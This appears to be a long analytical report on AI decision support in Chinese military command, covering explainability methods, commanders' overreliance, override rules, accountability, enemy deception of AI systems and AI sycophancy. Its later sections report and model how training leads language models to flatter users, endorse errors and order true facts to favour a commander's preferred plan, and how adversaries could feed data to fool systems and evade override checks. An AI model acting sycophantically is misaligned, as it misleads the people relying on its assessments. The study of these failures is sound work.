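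Xiong and colleagues test the result with ablation simulations, in which the experimenter removes inputs from the model. If the scores attribute most of a decision to dive to height, a drone without height data should fly worse, and a drone without some low-scoring input should fly about as well as before. They report that the rebuilt model kept its original performance and that the ablation runs supported the explanations. However, they describe both results only qualitatively, so performance could have dropped slightly. Judging inputs by their usual contribution is also risky, because an input such as the fuel gauge may matter in only one flight out of a hundred, and a model without it would perform well in most simulations.

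Still, this is a better check than asking people whether an explanation looks reasonable, because a wrong explanation can fail it.

The method serves a pilot and would need considerable changes to serve a joint commander, who directs forces from several services. It analyses slices of a flight path that the drone has already flown, so it suits a debriefing or a running commentary during the fight. The commander at the river needs the reasons before anyone moves. A staff could perhaps apply the method to a simulated run of plan A, but the explanation would then be only as reliable as the simulation of the enemy.

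The inputs also differ. A drone's height is a measurement, while "north bank empty" is a conclusion that a person or another piece of software drew from images. The commander would want to know who looked at the images and how good the images were. PLA Daily's warning about uncertainty hidden in every link of the command process applies here. If a conclusion depends on three steps that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A list of Shapley values for the final model would not show the uncertainty from these earlier steps.

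### Rules, graphs and written reasons

Like Shapley values, LIME explains a model from outside. It makes many small random changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Because the changes to the inputs are random, two runs can give different reasons for the same recommendation, which would be a problem in a command post. *Research on Explainability Methods for Unmanned Combat Decision-Making Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of LIME that uses a second neural network to make the explanations more stable.

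The decision algorithm still needs explaining even though it already combines reinforcement learning with an expert system, meaning a set of rules written by people. Adding rules to a learned model evidently did not make it transparent. To be transparent, the decision has to come from the rules themselves. Planning software that excludes any bridge rated below 40 tonnes when the column includes tanks can show the commander the rule and the figure that triggered it, which is exactly how it reached the decision. The drawback is that people have to write the rules and rewrite them when tactics change.

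A similar approach uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things (this bridge carries this road, this road leads to that village). The software can display the chain of links behind a conclusion. *基于时序知识图谱的空中目标行为意图识别方法* (2026), by Li Tianxin, Sun Peng and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University, uses a graph that changes over time to recognise what enemy aircraft intend to do. Interest in this approach continues. *2026年度开放基金指南* (2026) is a call for research from 大数据与决策国家级重点实验室, a big-data and decision laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology. Its twelve topics include an ontology for command decisions (a formal scheme of the things a commander deals with and the relations among them) and trustworthy joint decision-making by groups of AI agents.

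Large language models can produce explanations that look much more like a staff officer's briefing. *Command-agent*, by Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), applies these models to war simulation and command decisions. A commander could ask such a model to explain its recommendation and get a fluent paragraph in seconds, without anyone having to write rules or maintain a graph.

*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison covering four command tasks. It describes traditional knowledge graphs, which people build with rules and templates, as accurate, highly explainable and undemanding of computing power, but says they take a lot of manual work and transfer poorly to new fields. A language model can build the graph automatically, but it may introduce redundant or contradictory facts. A commander could then follow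 a clear chain of links to contradictory information, such as a bridge listed at both 40 and 60 tonnes.

Qiu and colleagues say that staff still write most plans by hand. A language model can quickly produce several in a highly standard format, but the plans may be hard to carry out and may contain invented facts. They list explainability among the strengths of older methods but never among those of the language model. Oddly, they also call the process highly explainable when deep neural networks extract events from reports, although other engineers complain that such networks are black boxes. Qiu and colleagues may mean that people can follow the stages of the processing, which is different from knowing why the network chose one answer over another.

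They print a sample answer from their own model to the question of how many steps there are in reaching a command decision. It lists five: analyse the enemy, judge the situation, make a plan, determine the decision, and carry out the decision. The fourth is the decision itself and the fifth comes after it, so neither is a step towards reaching it. But the answer is tidy, numbered and in the right vocabulary, and a tired officer would probably accept it without checking.

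Three of these engineers also worked on Aiwu, a military language model that Cui, Gao and colleagues present in *Aiwu Large Model+*. Their paper comes from the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force separate from the PLA but also under the Central Military Commission. The paper claims that Aiwu has advantages in handling several kinds of input and in understanding military terms for specific tasks, but a model can do both well and still give poor reasons for its recommendations.

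Some systems try to show commanders what information is missing. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a battalion-level assistant that a team led by Bo Huang at the National University of Defense Technology built with language models. It points out dangers and gaps in the commander's information. That is closer to what the commander at the river needs than another list of reasons for plan A, because people often make bad assumptions where information is missing. The team tested the system against five experts with an average of 12 years of service in a simulated beach landing. The command team acted 43% faster than before, and under jamming the system recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy. These results measure speed and memory, but not whether the system pointed out the gaps that mattered.

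### Does an explanation produce understanding?

Written reasons can improve a decision without explaining it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on 136 military scenarios, compared five models with and without a prompt to reason in writing first. With written reasoning, decision quality rose by an average of 0.02 points and compliance with legal and ethical requirements by 3.8 percentage points. The study attributes this to models being more likely to bring up the law before choosing an action when they have to write out their steps. It found no evidence that the models had become better at complex tactics.

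This is a decent argument for making models write reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons match the computation. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so it can write a good justification for a recommendation even if that justification played no part in producing it. Suppose the planner recommends the northern bridge because most crossings in the exercise records took place there, and a language model then writes that the northern route offers better concealment. The commander finds the woods on the map and accepts plan A, having checked a reason that the planner never used.

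The staff can test whether concealment affected the score, at least in an exercise, by deleting the woods from the data and running the planner again. If plan A still scores 0.87, concealment had no effect. The ablation runs on the drone used the same method, which works on any explanation that names a fact, provided someone has the time and can edit the data.

Accurate explanations can take too long to read. A planner with 40 inputs and three plans produces 120 Shapley values. At five seconds each, reading them takes ten minutes, half of the commander's twenty. If command became 43% faster, those twenty minutes would shrink to about fourteen if the figure means 43% more speed, or about eleven if it means 43% less time. Showing only the top three reasons would shorten the reading but leave out the bridge, which has a value of 0.04.

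People can also find one style of explanation much easier to follow than another. Wang, Yuan and Rau (2024) had 48 people play a modified game of Mahjong with an AI partner that gave global, deductive or contrastive explanations. Global explanations describe how a system works in general, and contrastive ones give the reason the partner made one move and not another. Participants found global explanations the easiest to understand and the least tiring.

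A commander choosing between two plans would naturally want a contrastive explanation of why one is better. But Lin, the most successful of the hypothetical commanders, needed only to know in general which cases the system handled badly, and an officer can learn that in peacetime, without time pressure. The Mahjong findings may not apply to a river crossing, and an explanation that is easy to understand does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

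*No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), a study of explanations and user feedback, warns that explanations can also encourage over-reliance or undermine trust. At the river, a neat list of reasons may lead the commander to stop checking the plan, while one silly reason on the list may lead the commander to reject a sound plan.

Wu and colleagues separate measures of the system from measures of the user, and most of the tests above measure the system. Xiong and colleagues' paper shows how easily a claim about one can become a claim about the other. The English abstract posted in November 2025 describes the method as helping pilots understand the drone's decision logic. The version in the journal's 2026 issue gives the aim as explaining the basis of the drone's decisions and no longer mentions pilots. Simulations can support the later claim, but the earlier one would need tests with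 pilots.

A fairly direct way to test whether a commander understands a recommendation is to change one fact and ask what the system will now recommend. A commander who understands why the system chose plan A should be able to say whether it would still choose that plan if a bridge were down, while one who has merely been reassured will guess. Even a commander who can predict the system's answer may not know when that answer is wrong and should be rejected.

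A list of reasons helps a commander spot a bad recommendation only if the commander knows something the system doesn't. Suppose the system recommends crossing a river and its top reason is "north bank empty". If a scout has just seen infantry digging in there, the commander can reject the plan in seconds. Without the scout's report, the same list looks like a good argument for crossing.

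## Why do Chinese authors fear overreliance, and when should a commander overrule AI?

If a system's advice is usually good, a commander who follows it will usually do well and see less and less point in checking it. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan fear that such a commander may end up handing over the decision itself. In their December 2026 PLA Daily article, they want commanders to stay positive about AI and use the efficiency it brings. But they describe four things AI does well for a commander, each of which comes with a temptation.

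### Four temptations

Sun and Li say a map that updates in real time from many kinds of sensor can make commanders "optimistic" enough to believe they have a God's-eye view (上帝视角) of the battle. A commander who believes this may underestimate the enemy, or misjudge the situation because the information is partial or false. For example, a brigade's screen might show a riverbank in green because a drone has just flown over and found nobody, or because no drone has flown over since midnight. If the screen uses the same green for both, the commander can't tell which it is and probably won't think to ask.

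The plans are also tempting because they can look "almost perfect" (近乎完美). Sun and Li think some commanders will come to depend on them without noticing, and may even give up the final decision on matters of life and death. They call this 唯算是从, roughly "obeying only the algorithm". The phrase adapts 唯命是从, an idiom for doing whatever one is told, by replacing the character for "order" (命) with the one for "calculate" (算).

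This could happen gradually. Checking takes time, and a commander who has checked thirty plans and found them all sound will start to think the time was wasted. But a system that gets one plan in twenty wrong still has a better than one-in-five chance of producing thirty sound plans in a row.

Fast links let a commander send an order straight to a single small unit and watch the result. Sun and Li warn against the "impulse" to do so, because a commander who runs small tactical actions loses sight of the whole battle. Such micromanagement can also lead to overreliance on advice, since a brigade commander who spends fifteen of the twenty minutes steering one reconnaissance squad has only five left to question plan A.

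Commanders may be tempted to leave drones and other units that can find and strike targets on their own to operate unsupervised. If commanders delegate too much, Sun and Li expect scattered forces, unfocused fire and local advances that the rest of the force can't support. Units without firm limits might also pursue damage for its own sake, and break the rules of engagement or cross a political "bottom line". So Sun and Li want commanders to keep moderate control over the main actions, the key points and the thresholds for action. An article on "flexible command" that PLA Daily ran in October 2026 is keener on delegation, and calls for commanders to adjust subordinates' authority as the situation changes, though still under centralized command. The two articles may well be compatible, but Sun and Li's word "moderate" (适度) is too vague for a commander to know how much control is too much.

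Sun and Li write that "some commanders" easily become dependent on algorithms, but they name no unit or exercise where this happened. They are warning about a habit they think likely, and their article is weak evidence that PLA commanders already have it.

### The override rule

Sun and Li write that during planning, the commander is the final check on the system's suggestions and should not believe them too readily. During the operation, they say a human should step in at once and take back the authority to decide if an instruction from the system conflicts logically with the operational design (作战设计).

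They don't define "operational design." Officers generally use the term for the commander's overall concept of an operation, which covers its purpose, main effort, order of events and the limits nobody may cross.

Only the second instruction specifies when it applies. Sun and Li tell the commander with twenty minutes to be careful with plan A, but they don't explain what would justify rejecting it. A commander can take back authority only after delegating it, so the override rule fits a system that already has a task, such as routing convoys, better than one that only offers a ranked list.

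They base both instructions on a distinction between "doing things right" (正确地做事), which they say machines can manage, and "doing the right thing" (做正确的事), which depends on people. They argue that a machine cannot replace judgement that comes from a commander's experience, intuition and sense of responsibility.

### An order that looks wrong and is right

Suppose the commander has chosen plan B, a crossing at the southern pontoon with a feint at the northern bridge, which is intact tonight. The system has authority to route the columns. At 3:10 it orders the lead battalion to turn round and cross by the northern bridge. This plainly conflicts with the plan, so the commander takes back authority and sends the battalion on to the pontoon. But the system had data from a river gauge 20 kilometres upstream, where the water had risen a metre and a half in an hour. At 4:00 the flood tears the pontoon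 loose with trucks on it.

In another version of the scenario, the river stays low that night, but the enemy has hidden a gun battery within range of the pontoon. The system hasn't detected the battery and keeps sending trucks south, as designed. Because nothing conflicts, the rule doesn't require the commander to step in, and the battalion drives into the shelling.

The rule detects disagreement, not error:

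| | Order fits the design | Order conflicts with the design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System is right | Commander rightly leaves it alone | Commander steps in and may discard a good order |
| System is wrong | Nothing triggers the rule | Commander steps in and may prevent a disaster |

Whether the rule helps depends on how often conflict and error go together. Suppose the system issues 100 orders, of which 80 are right. Of the 20 wrong orders, 8 conflict with the design, and so do 12 of the right ones. If the commander goes back to the design every time, and the design is right whenever the system is wrong, the rule corrects 8 errors and throws away 12 good orders. The total falls from 80 to 76, and the 12 errors that fitted the design are still there. (If only 4 of the right orders had conflicted with the design, the total would have risen to 84.)

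The rule looks worse when the system is more accurate. Suppose that 95 of the 100 orders are right, and that 40% of wrong orders and 15% of right ones still conflict with the design. The commander now intervenes about 16 times, but only 2 of those orders are wrong, compared with 8 out of 20 with the weaker system. In the other 14 or so cases, the commander has probably missed something.

AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, set off the PLA's debate about AI in command. It is also a difficult case for Sun and Li's rule. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was so strange that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Simpson's *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* considers what such a move would mean for a commander. A supervisor told to step in whenever a move conflicted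 with sound strategy would probably have vetoed move 37.

Go suits a machine much better than war does, though. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and AlphaGo had practised on millions of games under those rules.

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) begin by asking whether the reader would stake thousands of lives on a strategy that looks catastrophic in light of all their training and experience. Their example is a human commander, General Ulysses Grant, in his 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant moved his army past the Confederate fortress, crossed the Mississippi below it and marched inland with only a thin supply line. His subordinate William Sherman advised against the plan, but Vicksburg surrendered that July.

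Sherman could argue with Grant, and he knew Grant's record. A commander who receives a strange order from an AI system may be unable to argue with it and may not know its record. Vicksburg is also famous partly because Grant's gamble succeeded, and many plans that look disastrous to experienced officers really are disastrous. So the example shows that a strange order isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show that a commander should ignore the strangeness.

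### Stepping in without throwing the order away

Sun and Li's rule is much more sensible if the commander can take back authority without discarding the order. They tell the commander to intervene and decide, not to return to the original design every time. At 3:10, then, the commander could halt the column, ask why the system chose the northern bridge, learn about the river gauge, and personally give the same order. This would take perhaps four minutes and save the battalion. On this reading, the rule determines when the commander should review an order, and the commander then decides based on what the review shows.

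A commander also has good reason to step in even when the system is probably right, because other units are acting on the design. The artillery has its guns trained on the southern bank, and the troops making the feint in the north expect to be alone there. A sudden switch north could send the lead battalion across without fire support and into the middle of the feint. Someone has to move everyone else to the new plan or cancel the switch. Sun and Li may have had this in mind, since they worry a good deal about local actions that the rest of the force can't follow.

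The distinction between doing things right and doing the right thing can make the rule more precise, because some conflicts between commander and system are about aims. Suppose the system sends the battalion over an exposed bridge because its formula rewards speed, but the commander's orders are to keep the battalion intact for the next day. The commander should overrule it without much thought, because the system has no better information about the operation's purpose. The same applies if the system's order would break the law or a limit set by a superior.

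Other conflicts are about facts, such as whether the pontoon will hold. The commander's rank and experience can't settle these, and the system may have detected something the staff missed. The commander should overrule it after learning that it lacked a relevant fact or had one wrong, for example because a gauge was broken. If there is no such reason and no time to look for one, the choice depends on whether the commander or the system has been right more often in similar cases, and on which mistake would do more harm.

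A commander who overrules the AI only when its advice conflicts with the design will still miss every error that fits the design. Such conflicts would rarely arise with a system that tells commanders what they want to hear. SCMP reports that PLA Daily has also raised this danger.

### Who answers for the decision?

Another Chinese argument for human control doesn't depend on whether commanders or AI are right more often. PLA Daily published a version of it on 31 December 2024, and The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, summarises it in English. According to the PLA Daily article, human commanders can reflect on their actions, refine their plans and take responsibility for them, but AI can do none of this. The article argues that AI should therefore remain a tool, with humans making the final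 decision, and prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes".

That slogan doesn't fit decision support very well. In the river example, the system writes the plans and human engineers build the pontoon, which is nearly the reverse. The same article also describes machines that analyse data and suggest actions while commanders decide, which is much closer to what Sun and Li have in mind two years later. "Humans plan" can still be true if it means that humans set the aims and approve the result, but by that definition a commander who approves whichever plan the system ranks first has also "planned".

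The article's second reason for leaving the final decision to a human is that this protects against errors from the black box, which is true only if the human can catch them. The article also says that AI works within predefined boundaries and often lacks originality. AlphaGo's Move 37 makes that hard to accept as a general rule, and a commander who believed it would be quick to dismiss a surprising order as a malfunction.

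The argument from responsibility also has a gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with a remark on responsibility from 1961 testimony by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the American nuclear navy: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you." If Rickover was right, a commander who lets the system route the columns is just as responsible as one who routes them personally. The need for someone to answer for the result then requires only that a human answer for delegating the decisions, not that a human make each one.

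The argument for human control also needs the premise that it is unfair or useless to hold people responsible for something they had no real chance to influence. Most people would accept that. It follows that a commander should be held responsible for an order only if they had the time, information and power to change it, not just because their name is on it.

Writers easily conflate responsibility with good judgement, as in a story that Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun told in PLA Daily in August 2026. A company in the 77th Group Army held a role-play on whether AI could be a good company commander. On an imaginary march through mountains, some soldiers asked for ten minutes' rest. The AI system judged from their physiological data that they hadn't reached their limits and ordered them to keep marching. The company's political instructor, who played the human commander, let them rest for a few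 minutes and told them how Chinese troops had marched to Samso-ri in the Korean War. In the discussion afterwards, most of the soldiers stressed things a machine would never do, such as comfort a soldier in low spirits or step forward to take responsibility in a crisis.

Nobody tested which decision would have got the company to its objective. Samso-ri is also an odd choice of story, because the division that reached it in November 1950 might have been too late if it had rested a few more times. It covered some 70 kilometres of mountain country in about 14 hours and, by Chinese accounts, arrived only minutes ahead of the American troops it had come to cut off. The instructor may still have been right about morale, which the sensors didn't measure, and would certainly have been answerable for the result, though that doesn't make the decision right.

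The Chinese government uses similar language abroad. On 11 March 2026, a journalist asked the Defence Ministry about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that letting AI influence war decisions too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death, erodes ethical restraint and accountability and could even lead to a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator*. Jiang said China believes that humans must lead in military uses of AI.

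The ministry's English text adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, a clause that the Chinese text lacks. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) repeats the addition for foreign readers. The Chinese text is more relevant to decision support, because a system can influence a decision too much without controlling any weapon. But it doesn't define how much influence is too much, and the whole statement is a criticism of the United States, so it is poor evidence of any rule inside a PLA headquarters. The reference to *The Terminator* is also unhelpful. Filler thinks that fears of runaway machines distract from more immediate dangers, and a tired officer approving plan A without reading it is a much more ordinary problem.

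### Responsibility in seconds

PLA Daily (2021) printed a list of how long it took in recent wars to get from observing something to acting on it:

| War | Length of the cycle |
| --- | --- |
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time, for drones that both find and strike |

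The figures aren't comparable, because attacking a tank with a drone is a different task from planning a campaign, and a brigade still needs hours to cross a river. But the article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). This is nearly the opposite of Sun and Li's advice to rely on experience and intuition as the final check.

PLA Daily still publishes both views. In July 2026 it ran a complaint by He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong that a traditional strike passes through several human decision points one after another. The delay gives the enemy command post time to move, go silent or put out decoys. They want algorithms to assign targets and plan fires, and decisions to run in parallel instead of queuing for approval.

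Approvals can run in parallel without shortening anyone's review. If four officers each need five minutes, working in parallel cuts the total from twenty minutes to five. However, the fourth officer no longer knows what worried the third. And if the enemy command post will move in one minute, even five minutes is too long, and someone will want to shorten the reviews.

In *Preventing Blind Trust*, Jeong and Yeo cite reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds on each target generated by an AI system called Lavender in the war with Hamas. They write that the human can quickly become a "passive validator". Lavender picked people to attack rather than ranking crossing plans, but the time pressure works the same way. If each reason takes five seconds to read, an officer with 20 seconds can read three and has five seconds left to compare them with everything else. In *The Myth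 of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) questions whether having a person in the process is a safeguard in itself. Cognitive offloading means leaving mental work to a tool, and an officer who does this can approve every order without judging any of them.

PLA Daily assigns responsibility to commanders, and affirms it more and more often according to a count in War on the Rocks, but a commander with seconds to decide usually can't exercise it. The commander can still press a button, and a court martial can later establish who pressed it, which provides some accountability but does little to protect the battalion.

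The commander could exercise this responsibility before the operation, when there is time to think. For example, the commander could decide that the system may reroute supply trucks without approval, needs approval to move a fighting battalion, and may never send anyone across the northern bridge. Sun and Li's points about key actions and thresholds suggest something like this. The commander would then answer for carefully considered limits rather than for an approval given in seconds. But the commander would have to foresee what might go wrong, and could not know when forbidding the northern bridge at noon that the river would flood at four in the morning.

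### How an enemy could use a commander's trust

An enemy can exploit overreliance without interfering with the AI system. The American think tank FPRI (2025) argues that if the PLA relies on algorithm-generated tactics in combat, US and allied forces could respond with unexpected moves that AI can't adjust to in time. For example, an enemy might blow up its own best bridge, which no unit ever did in an exercise. FPRI may underestimate how fast newer systems adapt, but even if the software adapts quickly, a commander who has stopped thinking about alternatives will be slow to notice the surprise.

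False data works more directly. Suppose hiding a company on the north bank fools the system 30% of the time. If the commander checks every plan against other sources and catches 70% of the deceptions that fool the system, the enemy succeeds 9% of the time. Once the commander stops checking, the enemy succeeds 30% of the time without improving its methods. The enemy could also leave the system alone for weeks while the commander's trust grows, and save the deception for the crossing that matters.

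Sun and Li's override rule doesn't help against an enemy that can guess the commander's design, because the enemy can feed the system data that support it. For example, if the commander wants to cross in the north, the enemy can make the north look empty to the drones, and the system will recommend crossing there. The drone data, the recommendation and the commander's design all agree, so nothing triggers the rule.

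He, Xu and Liu want to counter deception with learning models that combine heat, radio signals, terrain and the timing of communications, so that a target hidden from one sensor can be detected by another. This should help against a simple decoy. If a decoy has a 20% chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the chances are independent, it fools all three less than 1% of the time. But an enemy that knows which signs the model uses can build a decoy that gives off heat, transmits radio signals and times them like a real headquarters. The chances are then no longer independent, and the decoy could fool all three sensors close to 20% of the time. The commander would see three sensors agree and feel more certain than before.

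In their article on destroying enemy command posts, they recommend attacking what a command post does rather than the building. They consider a headquarters beaten if it still stands but can no longer make useful decisions. An opponent could apply the same reasoning to a PLA headquarters by leaving it intact and feeding it bad data.

Officers in Taiwan are considering similar ideas. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese naval journal on the PLA's AI wargaming, lists interference with an opponent's AI as a keyword. Another Taiwanese naval paper, *論現代情監偵標定下的分散部署與存活率* (2026), discusses dispersing forces to make the enemy less confident by adding friction and ambiguity to its intelligence, targeting and decision analysis. A PLA commander could therefore face efforts to make an AI system look either more or less reliable than it is, from different opponents or from the same one at different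 times.

A commander who checks only when something looks wrong will miss the deceptions that matter most, because the enemy designs them to look right. It would help to also check some plans that look fine, chosen at random so that the enemy can't predict which. If the commander sends a scout to verify one plan in five, there is about an even chance of checking at least one of three separate deceptions. The scout should report by a route that doesn't pass through the system, and the commander has to read the report even when the system shows no problem.

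## What happens when AI tells a commander what they want to hear?

An AI system may fit its advice to what the commander already thinks, so a bad plan can look right even without enemy deception. This tendency of AI models to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. PLA Daily warned about it in an article on 9 June 2026, which Liu (2026) reported on the next day in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

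PLA Daily attributes sycophancy in AI models to the way developers train them and to feedback loops between models and people. It says sycophantic models may endorse blatant errors over objective facts and shut users into "information cocoons" that reinforce their prejudices. They may also distort assessments and ignore alternatives to justify a choice the user has already made. The article calls this a "severe threat" to a military that increasingly relies on automated systems, and calls for action to keep it from harming PLA operations.

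The article's main concern is command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, where generative AI is spreading quickly. It predicts more tactical and strategic miscalculations, more losses and more collateral damage. For example, an intelligence officer who thinks the enemy is about to withdraw might ask a model for signs of withdrawal and get a page of them. In a wargame, a language model playing the enemy might put its reserves exactly where the planner had said they would be. The wargame is probably the worse case, because staff who saw the plan win nine games out of ten would think it had been tested.

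According to PLA Daily, the dangers of sycophantic AI in military use "far exceed those in daily life". The stakes are far higher, but many planning systems, such as a formula that ranks river crossings, can't be sycophantic because they don't take the commander's opinion as an input. A commander can still get the same effect by adjusting the weights until their preferred option ranks first. The problem arises with language models, including those that only explain another program's ranking.

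These harms are predictions, and the topic was already in the news. The day before the PLA Daily article appeared, CCTV News (央视新闻) had reported in *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* (2026) that a man from Hebei lost 600 yuan by following a model's advice on changing a flight. When he demanded compensation, the model produced a reply promising to pay and requesting his payment code. No money came, and he filed a lawsuit against the model, which the model had drafted, with the Beijing Internet Court. The PLA Daily article may therefore have been prompted more by national discussion of the topic than by anything that happened in a headquarters.

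### How training produces agreement

One reason AI models tell people what they want to hear is that they first learn from human writing, and people often go along with each other to keep the peace. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that score well. Tian Tian, an AI safety practitioner whom CCTV News interviewed, says people rate answers partly by whether they find them pleasant.

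Developers usually turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each one half the time. Suppose answers A and B are otherwise equally good, but A agrees with the user and B doesn't, and raters choose A 60% of the time. A's reward is then higher by r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

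Training can turn this small gap into a strong tendency to agree. Developers commonly reward high scores and subtract a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. The optimum under this scheme multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.41/β). If the original model agreed half the time, the trained model would agree 60% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the odds would rise about 58-fold and it would agree 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

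Raters also like correct answers, which works against sycophancy when they can tell which answers are correct. Suppose they choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time when both are equally agreeable. Correctness is then worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with 0.41 for agreement. If the two rewards add up, a correct but unwelcome answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong but agreeable one. On a harder question, raters might pick the correct answer only 55% of the time. Correctness is then worth only 0.20, so the wrong but agreeable answer gets the higher reward.

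This fits Tian's observation that current models rarely err when asked whether the sun or the moon is closer to the Earth, but lean towards the user's preference on ambiguous questions. A commander's question about whether an enemy will defend a particular beach is very ambiguous.

### How sycophantic are the models?

*AI越“懂你”，青年越需要“我再想想”* (China Youth Daily 中国青年报, 2026) describes a 2026 *Science* study of 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did. If people approved in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in about 60. People may be too harsh, so this doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But after a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were surer that they were right in a real quarrel and less willing to take responsibility or make up.

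The participants also trusted the sycophantic answers more and preferred them. An army that tested two assistants and bought the one its officers preferred could therefore get the worse one.

Li Aimei (李爱梅, 2026), in *AI越“懂你”，我们越要保持清醒*, describes a more direct test of the effect of training, an Oxford study in *Nature* that tuned five models to be warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as general knowledge, fact-checking and medical questions. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a falsehood, particularly when the user sounded sad or expressed a mistaken view.

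A headquarters does not need a warm assistant, so it could avoid the sycophancy that comes with warmth by not asking for one. Any sycophancy from ordinary training would remain. Both studies concern civilian uses, and a model that flatters someone about a personal quarrel may behave differently when working with a tide table.

### Choosing a landing site

Suppose a brigade commander has to choose between two beaches for a landing. The commander types that East Beach looks best and asks an AI assistant to prepare the case for the morning briefing. The staff's files contain four relevant facts, and the assistant could present them quite differently depending on how the commander asks:

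| Fact in the files | After a neutral question | After the commander names East Beach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh digging behind East Beach | First point: possible enemy positions | Last point: disturbed ground, purpose unconfirmed |
| One road off East Beach | A single road that the enemy could block | A direct road inland |
| West Beach an hour further from the objective | A delay of one hour | First point: a delay that could cost surprise |
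| Two roads off West Beach | A way out if one is blocked | Left out |

The second briefing contains no invented facts. The ground is disturbed, nobody has confirmed why, and the road does lead inland. China Youth Daily calls this an error of sincerity (真诚性错误), in which the reasons may all be sound but the model has picked and ordered them to reach the answer the user wanted. Its example is a graduate who leans towards the better paid of two jobs and asks whether young people should put money first. The newspaper distinguishes this from an error of truth (真实性错误), which is praise or approval without enough evidence. Asking the assistant for its reasons wouldn't help the commander much, because the second briefing already consists of reasons.

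The digging does appear in the second briefing, in last place. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (Srivatsan, 2026), an article in an Indian military journal, argues that AI systems can easily generate surprising scenarios but fail to prioritise them. Srivatsan, a retired commander, thinks systems trained on past data and existing doctrine push officers towards orthodox plans, and that sycophancy makes this worse by amplifying the commander's bias. That seems right for an orthodox commander. But if the commander has an unorthodox idea, sycophancy favours it while the training favours doctrine, and the assistant might support a reckless plan that doctrine would have ruled out.

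### When agreement is only an echo

A commander who can't inspect the beach can compare the assistant's recommendation with their own judgement. This is a good check if the two are independent. Suppose one of two beaches is the right choice, and the commander picks it 70% of the time and the assistant 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%. When they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time.

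If the assistant simply copies the commander, they always agree and are right 70% of the time, exactly as often as the commander alone. The commander may still feel 90% sure. An assistant that copies in half of all cases, at random, falls in between:

| Assistant copies the commander | Assistant is right | They agree | Right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 80% | 62% | 90% |
| Half the time | 75% | 81% | 78% |
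| Always | 70% | 100% | 70% |

If the assistant copies the commander's answer half the time, its accuracy falls by only five points, so a routine test might not reveal the copying. But the commander loses more than half of what they gain from the assistant's agreement. Agreement also rises from 62% to 81%, which makes the assistant look better to a commander who judges it by how often it agrees with them.

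Disagreement, however, is still as informative as it would be from an assistant that never copies. If the half-copying assistant recommends West Beach after the commander has named East Beach, it can't be copying, and it is right about 63% of the time, the same as the assistant that never copies. So the commander should be more suspicious of agreement and take disagreement at least as seriously as before. An officer who relaxes when the system agrees and steps in when it conflicts with the plan does nearly the opposite.

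Asking more people doesn't necessarily get a commander independent advice. If three staff officers consult the same AI assistant, and the files it uses include the commander's preference, all three may repeat that preference. The same thing happens without AI when subordinates report what their superiors want to hear.

### Kwik's remedies

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) analysed sycophancy in military decision support a year before PLA Daily's warning. Kwik, a researcher in international law, expects sycophancy to aggravate users' existing biases in the short term, which is close to PLA Daily's argument. In the long term, Kwik expects it to lead the whole organisation to trust the system too much. Judging by the numbers above, one way this could happen is that an assistant that copies its users' judgements agrees with them often, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

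Kwik's example is worse than a badly chosen beach. In its announcement of *Digital yes-men*, the Asser Institute describes an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The assistant makes a false statement that the officer would like to be true, rather than choosing the order of true reasons.

Developers can train models on text that challenges wrong assumptions instead of confirming them. They can also use reinforcement learning to penalise inaccurate answers that conform to the user's view. This requires knowing which answers are inaccurate, which is much harder for questions about an enemy's intentions than for questions about tides.

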